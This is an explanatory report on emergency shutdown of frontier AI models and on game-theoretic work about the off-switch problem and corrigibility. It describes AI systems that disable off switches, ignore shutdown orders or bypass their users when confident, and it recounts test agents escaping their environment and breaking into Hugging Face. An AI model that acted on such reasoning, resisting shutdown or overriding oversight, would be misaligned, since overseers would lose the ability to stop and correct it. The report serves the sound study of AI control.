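# Can AI developers credibly commit to shutting down deployed frontier models?

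## What it means to shut down a deployed AI model

Frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People use them to write, program and look things up, and increasingly to carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A model is deployed once people outside the company that developed it can use it. An emergency shutdown withdraws a deployed model from all its users at short notice because of a danger, such as a flaw that testing missed or a criminal use that nobody foresaw.

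Other industries have long had emergency stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, describes the automatic systems that refineries and chemical plants use to halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. Politicians have borrowed the phrase "kill switch" for AI, and a bill before the US Congress would require developers to have one. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all users after an order from the US government. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, opens with this episode.

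An AI model is a set of computer files, and any number of machines can run copies of it at once. The steps needed to shut the model down depend on whose machines they are.

### How a model reaches its users

The essential part of those files is the weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. Users send requests through an app, and customers' programs send them through an API, which lets one piece of software use another. Computers in a data centre run the model on each request and send back only the answer.

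Shutting down a model of this sort mostly means no longer answering requests. The developer can do this in software or by cutting the servers' power or network connection. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutdown as relatively straightforward as long as the AI stays inside data centres.

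OpenAI's *Control Room*, which the company announced in November 2026, shows how a shutdown can work. It covers OpenAI's research computers, not its public service, but the same principle applies to both. Every research job receives an identification number. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model looks up that number in a central register and returns nothing if someone has marked the job as stopped. OpenAI says output ends at most 35 seconds after the decision to stop. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay exists because the system briefly stores permissions to cope with the volume of requests. If the register fails, all requests fail too, so a breakdown leaves the models off. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that chips could also be off by default, with each needing a fresh message every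 minute to keep working.

OpenAI says the public service is easier to halt because it is more centralised and already has tools for taking models down. These are the company's claims about its own equipment. The 35 seconds start at the decision and exclude the time people spend noticing a problem and arguing about it.

Many customers rent a model through a cloud company and never deal with its developer. Google's Vertex AI service, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls available while models are running, describes Google's procedures for ending services and a separate safety addendum on revoking access to certain models, including Claude Mythos and Fable. Withdrawing a model completely therefore also involves the cloud company's systems and contracts. Feldgoise and colleagues note more generally that the party able to carry out a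 shutdown may not be the developer. One remedy is a direct line of communication to the cloud operator, who can then shut off the hardware on request. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that heavy users of cloud computing set this up in advance.

A developer may be unable to shut down a model whose weights it has never published if someone else runs the computers. Anthropic told a US federal appeals court in April 2026 that it can neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). The claim helped Anthropic's case, since it was fighting an official finding that it was a risk to military supply chains. That finding rested partly on the theory that Anthropic might interfere with its own product. But the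 government's lawyer did not dispute the claim at a hearing in the same conflict, according to S&P Global.

Agents add another difficulty, because the rest of an agent may keep running after the developer cuts off the model's output. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions with tools such as web browsers, file systems and program code. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the code of a stopped job in OpenAI's research system stays active and can keep sending requests, which the system refuses. A program that the agent has already started on another machine would keep running, because it needs no further output from the model. Perez describes the activity of agents as spread across models, tools, cloud services and users, so stopping it at one point can leave it running at another.

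The organisation that uses an agent can also shut it down. Cybernews reports in *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a tool that stops an agent where it runs, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. In the same article, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security firm, objected that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. An incident in July 2026 supports his point. OpenAI agents under test escaped their enclosed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face shut them out but could not tell who had sent them. By Perez's account, another four days passed before OpenAI found that the attack had come from its own test. These agents were not a deployed product, but a shutdown switch would have been of little use to OpenAI until it knew the agents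 were its own.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot shut down these open-weight models in an emergency. Anyone who has the files can copy, alter and share them, and can run the model on their own computer or a rented one without sending requests that the developer could refuse.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version as a fallback model, meaning an older or safer model that serves users while another is withdrawn. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights and users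 were downloading the model more than three million times a month. A developer that stops distributing such a model can make it much harder to obtain, but existing copies keep working.

The developer can't rely on milder measures either. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests lasts longer because it changes the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that further training can undo any model's safeguards, given enough data, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious.

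Developers of open-weight models have to decide to stop before they publish the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) provides for suspending a release when a model crosses a danger threshold, but says that if the danger is discovered after publication, the response has to focus on the world around the model instead of the model itself. It cites the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as an example of a cautious, staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the developer offered wider access through an API, and finally it released the full weights. The developer could still have withdrawn the model during the first two stages.

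Open weights also limit what shutting down a closed model can achieve. If a thief copies and spreads a closed model's weights, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If that holds, a developer that withdraws a model because of what it can do may have only months before an open model that nobody can withdraw has similar abilities.

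### Stops that are not emergency shutdowns

Developers often halt work, but most of these halts don't affect deployed models. A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing or internal use. TechSpot reported that in August 2026 OpenAI suspended much of its internal work with Astra, a model it had not yet released, until that work met stricter security requirements. The main loss from a pause is research time.

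Shelving a release keeps a model from reaching the public, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request and released it in July. Nobody outside the company relied on the model yet, so the delay interrupted no service.

A developer can also restrict some users while still serving the rest. For example, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions that Anthropic cut off the Chinese Communist Party's use of Claude. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists many such partial measures, from a cap on requests per hour to a ban on high-stakes uses.

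Routine retirement removes a model for everyone, but it happens slowly and not in response to danger. OpenAI announces retirements by email and on a public page, and gives customers time to move to another model.

An emergency shutdown affects as many users as a retirement but comes without notice, as with the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Products that customers have built on the model may stop working, and people may get hurt if those customers are in the energy sector or the emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to arrange fallbacks in advance, such as weaker models or human operators. They also distinguish several kinds of shutdown: removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, and decommissioning it, which can include destroying its files. Removal from the market leaves the weights intact, so the developer can restore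 service once it has fixed the fault.

A company that pauses its training runs has shown that it will give up research time for safety, but it has not yet shown that it would keep a promise to take a product away from paying customers.

### Three conditions for a shutdown

An emergency shutdown can happen only if the AI system does not resist it, the developer has the technical means to carry it out, and the developer chooses to use them. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

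Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to resist shutdown, because the system will usually do worse at the goal once someone turns it off. This is true even if nobody designed the system to want to survive. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. A chatbot that only answers questions has few ways to resist. An agent with access to other computers has more, and Perez counts the July break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems outside the laboratory already act against the barriers meant to contain them. Formal work on corrigibility, which uses mathematical models of a machine and its overseer, addresses this condition but not the other two.

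A law can require developers to build and maintain the means to shut a model down, or give an official the power to order a shutdown. A developer can also bind itself through contracts or through a safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

A developer may be able to shut down a model even when it is unclear who has the authority to order it. In June 2026 Anthropic was clearly able to cut off access to its models, but the company and the government disagreed over who should decide and on what evidence. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from a public database of AI failures and found that no stop occurred in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the obstacle depended on the type of case. Someone usually had the practical ability to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and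 biased scoring but lacked clear legal authority, while the technical capacity was mostly absent in cases involving physical harm or agents. Two language models classified the incidents, and the database covers AI of every kind, so the figures are limited evidence about frontier models in particular. They do suggest that better technical means of shutdown would not be enough to stop many harms.

A promise to shut down a model is meant to ensure that the developer chooses to do so when the time comes. Promises of this type have a well-known weakness, which economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but no longer best when it must be carried out. Suppose a parent tells two quarrelling children on Thursday that one more fight will cancel Saturday's trip to the sea. If the children believe the threat, they behave and everyone goes. But if they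 fight anyway, going on Saturday is still better for everyone, including the parent, than staying indoors with two sulking children. Children who know their parent will expect this, so the threat does not deter them, even on Thursday.

A credible commitment is a promise that the person making it will still have reason to keep when the time comes. The parent may have meant the threat on Thursday, but sincerity doesn't make it credible. The parent could make it credible by adding a reason not to give in, for example by betting the grandmother more money than a day at the sea is worth that they will carry it out.

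A developer that promises before a release to shut a model down if it proves dangerous is in a similar position to the parent. The promise is easy to make, but keeping it when the danger appears may mean losing revenue and driving customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues expect the pressure against withdrawal to grow as more users come to depend on a model. The developer also has an excuse that the parent lacks. Everyone can see whether the children fought, but the people who decide on a shutdown may have to do so before the danger is confirmed, and those who would rather wait can ask for more evidence. Vermeer, who thinks a local switch is technically trivial, told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one".

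## The off-switch game: why an uncertain machine would accept shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, the computing pioneer Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" as a way to keep intelligent machines subservient. That works only if the machine lets people do it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) concluded that a machine has a reason to let them only if it is unsure what its user wants and treats the user's decision to stop it as evidence about that.

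### The trouble with a fixed goal

Much AI research models a machine as a program that picks the action with the highest average score on a fixed measure of success. If a robot's measure is whether the coffee arrives, the highest-scoring action can be to disable its own off switch. As Stuart Russell, a co-author of "The Off-Switch Game", puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

According to *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, writing a shutdown routine into the program would still leave the system with its reason to resist. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The off-switch game deals mainly with whether the machine prevents the press.

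Making a machine unsure of its goal can help only if the machine can learn more about what the goal is worth. Suppose a robot gives equal odds to the coffee being worth 5 or 15 to its owner. If it can't learn more, it will behave exactly like a robot that is certain the coffee is worth 10, because only the average affects its choices. This is a standard result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that an off switch gives the robot a way to learn more. A person who reaches for the switch usually has a reason, so her action is evidence of what she wants.

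### The players, the moves and the payoffs

A human and a machine play the game once. The machine is considering a single act, which is worth U to the human compared with the machine being off. U is positive if the act would help her and negative if it would harm her. She knows U. The machine doesn't, but it assigns a probability to each possible value. The machine's payoff is the same as the human's.

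The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer to the human by announcing the act and waiting for the human to press the switch or let the act go ahead.

| Machine's move | Payoff if the human would press the switch | Payoff if she would allow the act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
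| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

Suppose an AI agent looks after someone's computer and finds a folder that seems to hold old backups. Deleting the folder would free up space, which is worth 10 to the owner. But if the folder holds the only copy of something she needs, deleting it would leave her 20 worse off. The agent gives the good outcome a probability of 0.8 and the bad one 0.2. The owner knows what is in the folder.

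If the agent deletes the folder without asking, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. If it waits and the owner never makes a mistake, she allows the deletion when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The agent therefore does best by waiting, even though it thinks the deletion is probably fine.

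### Why waiting for a perfect human never hurts

The same reasoning works for any belief. A human who never errs allows the act when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting always produces the larger of U and 0. Write E for the average over everything the machine considers possible. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without waiting, the machine has to choose between acting and switching off on its present information, and the better of those is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to wait, which the paper calls Δ, is the difference:

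Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U, so on average waiting is worth at least as much as acting. It is also never less than 0, so waiting is worth at least as much as switching off.

Waiting beats acting by the expected harm that the human prevents, which in the example is 0.2 × 20 = 4. It beats switching off by the expected benefit that she lets through, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the smaller of these amounts, here 4. It is zero only if the machine is certain either that the act does no harm or that it does no good. A machine with any real doubt about whether the act is good or bad therefore strictly prefers to wait, which is the paper's first theorem.

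The theorem resembles one by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation. In the off-switch game, the machine learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative.

Waiting can benefit the machine only because her decision depends on U. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, switches the machine off, and spares it with probability q whatever is in the folder. Waiting is then worth q × 4, which is never more than the 4 the machine gets by acting. An interruption that carries no information about U loses work without any benefit to the machine, so it would do better to prevent it.

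### What the proof assumes

The biggest assumption is that the human presses the switch whenever the machine's act would be harmful, and only then. Russell's slides in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017) include half of this, that the human switches the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes for her. That protects the machine from pointless interruptions, but to be protected from the machine, she must also never fail to press the switch when she should. To meet both conditions, she has to understand what the machine is about to do, know whether it is good for her, and act in time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that she knows everything the machine knows.

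The proof also assumes that the machine's only aim is to benefit the human, but building such a machine is a large part of the safety problem. A machine with some other goal gains nothing from learning what the human prefers, so it has the same reason to resist shutdown as the coffee robot.

Waiting must also carry no penalty. In the example, the owner's answer is worth 4 to the agent, so it would accept a penalty of up to 4 for asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add such a penalty to the game and find that a machine with no uncertainty then never waits, even for a human who makes no mistakes, because it already has the answer.

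Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human's decision must also be the machine's only source of information about U. If the machine could learn what she wants another way, it might disable the switch, collect the information, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as a condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. A machine is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. A machine with a badly wrong belief can fail to defer even if the other conditions hold. The requirement that the machine have no other source of information looks hard to meet for a model trained on a large part of the internet, since it will already have learned a good deal about human preferences.

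Finally, the machine has to choose by expected value, as in the sums above. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Designers can therefore use the theorem to see what sort of reasoning would support deference, but not to predict whether a particular frontier model will allow a shutdown.

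### What human error does to the result

Real owners make mistakes. Suppose the owner of the computer gets it wrong with probability e, whichever kind of folder it is: she sometimes stops a harmless deletion and sometimes allows a disastrous one. The good outcome now contributes 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10, and the bad one subtracts 0.2 × e × 20. Waiting is worth

8 − 8e − 4e = 8 − 12e

Acting at once is still worth 4. Waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below one third. The agent therefore does better to consult an owner who is wrong a quarter of the time, but if she is wrong 40 per cent of the time, it expects to serve her better by going ahead without her.

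If the agent examines the folder more closely and lowers its probability of the bad outcome from 0.2 to 0.02, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e. The error rate that the agent can tolerate falls from a third to about 0.04. The owner is as reliable as before, but there are fewer bad deletions for her to catch, and each false alarm still loses as much value.

| Probability that the deletion is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Highest error rate at which the agent waits |
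|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.02 | 9.4 | 9.8 − 10.2e | 4% |
| 0.002 | 9.94 | 9.98 − 10.02e | 0.4% |

The more confident the agent is, then, the less reason it has to defer, even when its confidence is justified. If it is completely certain that the deletion is good, any human error rate above zero is too high for it to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, as a corollary, that a machine that is certain of U has a reason not to wait unless the human is perfectly rational.

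Neth gets a similar figure from Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, who decides whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Neth's version, Rob believes the booking is worth something between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so he is 90 per cent sure she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking first is worth only 40.5 even if Alice's answer is always right. Once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better to book without asking. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or not know what she wants, and Neth thinks misleading answers are too common for a designer to ignore.

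Neth explains that a machine can lose by consulting someone, despite Good's theorem, because a machine that defers hears the human's answer and also gives up the option of ignoring it. The folder example shows how giving up that option can leave the machine worse off. Suppose the probability of harm is 2 per cent, the owner errs 10 per cent of the time, and she tells the agent to stop. Most of her objections will be false alarms, because harmless folders are so much more common than harmful ones. Her objection raises the probability of harm to about 16 per cent, but the deletion is still worth about 5.3 on average. An agent that was free to decide for itself would therefore hear her objection and delete the folder anyway.

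When the owner's error rate is below the tolerable rate in the table, an objection from the owner is enough to change the agent's estimate from good to bad. Above that rate, the agent attributes the objection to human error. This is a problem for anyone who wants an off switch as protection, because the switch matters most when the machine is confident and wrong, and a confident machine has the least reason to leave the switch alone.

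### A more forgiving kind of error

An error rate that is the same for every decision is a crude model of a person. People are more likely to get it wrong when little depends on the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use what they call a noisily rational human, who allows the act with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here β measures how unreliable she is. If β is close to zero, she hardly ever errs, and if it is very large, her choices are close to random. For any β in between, she errs often when U is near zero and rarely when the stakes are high. With β set to 5, the owner of the computer would wrongly stop a deletion worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time, but would wrongly allow one worth −20 less than 2 per cent of the time. When the probability of harm is 0.2, waiting for her decision is worth about 7 and acting without it is worth 4, so the agent waits. When the probability of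 harm is 0.02, waiting is worth about 8.6 and acting 9.4, so an agent this confident goes ahead without her, even though she rarely makes serious errors.

The paper pairs this human with a machine whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean μ is the machine's best estimate of what the act is worth, and the standard deviation σ measures how unsure the machine is.

With a perfect human, the incentive to wait grows with σ and shrinks as μ moves away from zero in either direction. When μ and σ are both 10, the incentive is about 0.8. Doubling σ to 20 raises it to about 4. Leaving σ at 10 and doubling μ to 20 cuts it to less than 0.1.

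For a fallible human, write π(U) for the probability that she allows an act worth U, and π′(U) for how quickly that probability rises as U rises. The value of waiting is E[U × π(U)]. A standard identity for normal distributions splits this into two parts, μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]. Subtracting the value of the machine's best alternative, which is μ if μ is positive and 0 otherwise, leaves the paper's second theorem:

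Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess, either by stopping an act it expected to be good or by allowing one it expected to be bad. The term with Pr(C) is what the machine would lose from these interventions if they were random. The other term is what it gains because they aren't random. This gain is large if the machine is very unsure and the human's decisions respond strongly to the act's value. The machine waits when the gain exceeds the loss. If μ is exactly zero, there is no best guess to overrule, and waiting is best however unreliable the human is, provided her decisions have some connection with U.

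Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine can sometimes be right not to defer to a human. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do (σ is small) and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing it properly (β is large). With these values, the formula also favors not deferring.

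But the calculation that excuses the car for ignoring a toddler would also excuse a far more dangerous machine. A machine that wrongly attributes a competent engineer's objections to confusion will treat the engineer like the toddler. Nothing in the game independently establishes whether the person at the switch is competent, so the outcome depends on how accurately the machine estimates its own knowledge and the human's.

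### Machines that learn, and machines that stay unsure

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how a robot's obedience changes as it learns what its user wants. A human gives a series of orders, and the robot infers her preferences from them and can follow each order or do something else. If she sometimes gives a bad order, the best possible robot serves her better than one that always obeys, and it can do so only by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows an order only if the order is the best one available. Milli and colleagues still recommend that designers err on the side of obedience, because a real robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

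Benavoli and colleagues found the same dependence on uncertainty using standard machine-learning methods. In their setup, a human repeatedly tells the machine which of two options she prefers, and the machine uses her answers to estimate her preferences, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 slightly unreliable answers, a machine that kept only its best estimate, with no record of how uncertain it was, never deferred. They conclude that designers should avoid methods that don't represent uncertainty, and that even a rough approximation of it is much better than none.

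Designers could try to solve the problem by making machines permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. They imagine a company that programs a robot for customers it has never met. The robot gets a rough indication of what each customer wants, and the company can make it trust that indication less than it should. This strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it makes the robot less useful, because the robot still has to choose which act to propose and chooses badly if it ignores good evidence. The loss grows with the number of acts the robot has to choose from.

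A frontier model can take an enormous number of actions, so by this argument extra doubt would reduce its usefulness especially sharply. A developer selling such a model would also have a commercial reason to remove the doubt, since customers pay for an agent that does the work and may be annoyed by one that keeps checking with them. This second point goes beyond the paper, which doesn't model competing companies.

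### The general rule

The bell curve and the formula with β are convenient for calculation, but real beliefs and real mistakes needn't follow either. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to find the machine's best move for any belief and any pattern of human error. They show that five numbers are enough:

- the probability p that the act is good for the human;
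- the average benefit G of the act if it is good;
- the average harm L if it is bad;
- the probability r that the human allows a good act;
- the probability s that she stops a bad one.

Switching off is worth 0, as before, and acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L. If the machine waits, it collects the benefit of the good acts that the human allows and suffers the harm of the bad acts that she fails to stop:

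value of waiting = prG − (1 − p)(1 − s)L

The theorem as printed has s where 1 − s belongs, but the proof has the right term. Waiting beats acting when

(1 − p)sL > p(1 − r)G

The left side is the expected harm that the human prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that she blocks by mistake. A machine that would otherwise act should defer to her if the left side is larger. With the numbers from the folder and an error rate of e in both directions, the limit is again one third.

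Wängberg and colleagues replace the fallible human with a perfectly rational player who, with some probability, wants the exact opposite of what the human wants. This makes the situation a proper game between rational players, unlike in the original analysis. Benavoli and colleagues object that a person who makes mistakes isn't trying to harm herself, and that a machine in this version never learns her preferences. The objection to the psychology is fair, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, because the human has only two choices, and whenever she makes the wrong one she does exactly what her opposite would have done.

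A more serious limit on the rule is that multiplying r by the average benefit G assumes the human is equally likely to block a good act whether it is worth a little or a lot. Suppose half of all good acts are worth 1 and half are worth 19, so that G is 10, and the human wrongly blocks a fifth of them. If she blocks them at random, she loses 2 per good act. If she blocks only acts worth 1, she loses 0.2. The noisily rational human errs in the second way, so the five numbers understate the value of consulting her. Comparing harm prevented with benefit blocked is still correct, but the machine has to weight each mistake by the value lost.

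The rule separates two kinds of mistake that the folder example treated as one. If the owner stops a tenth of the harmless deletions and misses half of the harmful ones, she prevents an expected harm of 2 and blocks an expected benefit of 0.8, so the agent waits. If she instead stops half of the harmless deletions and misses only a tenth of the harmful ones, she prevents more expected harm, 3.6, but her false alarms block an expected benefit of 4, so the agent deletes the folder without asking.

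If the owner never presses the switch, waiting has the same outcome as acting. Both are worth 4, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch. If she presses it even occasionally, and only to stop harmful acts, the agent strictly prefers to wait. The agent can therefore still have an incentive to defer when the overseer lets nearly every harmful act through, whether from inattention or from self-interest, as when a developer would lose revenue by pressing the switch.

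## Where the off-switch result fails, and other designs

The off-switch result holds for a machine that has accurate beliefs, still has something to learn, and knows nothing relevant that its user doesn't. Researchers have shown how a machine can fail to defer when one of these conditions isn't met. Some have also designed machines that would accept shutdown for other reasons.

### A machine with a mistake in its code

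A machine interprets a person's order through beliefs that its programmers gave it, and programmers make mistakes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out the effects of a single sign error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a human whose goals it has to learn from her behaviour.

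In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe act, worth 1 to the human, and a risky act, worth 2 − 52θ. θ represents something about her preferences that only she knows and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50. She recommends an act, and the machine decides whether to follow her advice.

In one machine out of ten, the formula has a plus sign where the minus sign should be. The faulty machine therefore calculates the value of the risky act as 2 or 54, both more than 1, and takes the risky act whatever she recommends. It is uncertain about θ and has the right odds, but under its formula no value of θ would make her advice to hold back correct. The loss of 50 occurs in 5 per cent of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 and more than she can gain in all the other cases together.

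Adding an off switch partway through the risky act doesn't help. The faulty machine assigns a value of 0 to shutdown and 2 or more to finishing, so it can only interpret an order to stop as her mistake. Programmers could instead write a rule that makes the machine obey every shutdown order. She would then recommend the safe act, a sound machine would take it, and she would stop a faulty one before it did harm. The average payoff is 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, it will do so.

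None of this contradicts the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the machine's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that people want an off switch for when other safeguards have failed, and correct beliefs are one of those safeguards.

Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which the machine obeys for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human permanently. Carey responds with a counterexample, a machine whose code treats a good act and a bad one as the same act. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the trial, and then performs the bad act every time. If the good act is shutting down, the machine will ignore shutdown orders forever after the trial.

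Carey prefers a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. Even if much of its other code were wrong, the system must have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey considers such a design feasible but does not supply one. It would still depend on some code working, though far less of it.

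### A machine with nothing left to learn

Even a machine with sound code may stop deferring once it has learned enough from other sources, such as people's writing and behaviour. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a challenge from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, where much of the work on the off-switch game began.

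The article describes a hypothetical AI whose makers meant it to serve human preferences, but which plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only which colour that is, so it has a reason to consult people about it. It has no reason to let them switch it off for making paperclips, because no answer about colour would make paperclips a bad idea. Once it knows the colour, it has no reason to consult them at all.

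The same holds for any machine without uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues calculate that waiting for a person who makes mistakes gives such a machine only a weighted average of the payoffs from acting and switching off, and it already knows which of the two is better.

A machine that had learned its user's preferences perfectly would not need an off switch, since it would always do what she wanted. But this reply doesn't address the dangerous case Carey's argument raises, in which a machine has finished learning her preferences and is wrong about them.

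Another reply is that the machine may never finish learning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a machine can watch a person act and still be unsure what she wants, even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose a robot sees someone fill a kettle. That is the only sensible first step if she wants just tea, but if she wants a full breakfast, slicing bread would be just as good a start. If the robot began by thinking the two goals equally likely, it should now give tea a probability of two thirds, and no more. If both goals had the same best first steps, it would have learned nothing about which one she wanted.

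However, a machine that remains uncertain won't necessarily defer to a person. As with the coffee robot, uncertainty gives it a reason to wait only if the person's decision about the switch could reduce that uncertainty. Neth adds that an AI agent might not value learning, in which case even an informative decision would give it no reason to wait.

### When the machine has private information

Garber and colleagues keep most of the favourable assumptions. The human is rational, there is no penalty for consulting her, and the AI has exactly the same goals as she does. The researchers change only what the human and the AI can each observe.

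In one of their examples, the File Deletion Game, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

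| Her operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. The human refuses with version 1.0, because the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees with version 2.0, because it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff across both versions is 1.

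The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and checking with her only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, and no other plan does as well. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0. She would have refused it because she couldn't tell it from code that would crash her computer, but the AI can tell the difference, so it bypasses her for her own benefit.

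Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. They also show that telling the human more can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the human sees only whether the number starts with 1 or 2, the best plan is for the AI to ask every time, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking and consult her only about the kind that can crash her computer. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI no longer asks her in half of the cases.

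The AI could tell her what it knows. In the original game, if it reported "legacy" or "modern" before she decided, it could always wait for her, and the average payoff would rise to 2. But when an AI knows more than it can pass on, as an agent that has just read thousands of files would, a little extra communication can make it wait less often. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one more possible message takes the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

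All these plans maximise the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. They admit they don't know how often such situations arise in practice. A developer also can't tell from the outside whether an agent is skipping the off switch for its user's benefit or because its goal is faulty. To be able to stop the agent in either case, the developer would have to accept the lower payoff from one that always asks.

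### Making a machine indifferent to shutdown

Several researchers have looked for ways to make a machine accept shutdown even if it has learned the wrong thing about people. Nate Soares and colleagues set out what such a machine would have to do in *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their requirements, it should:

- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
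- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

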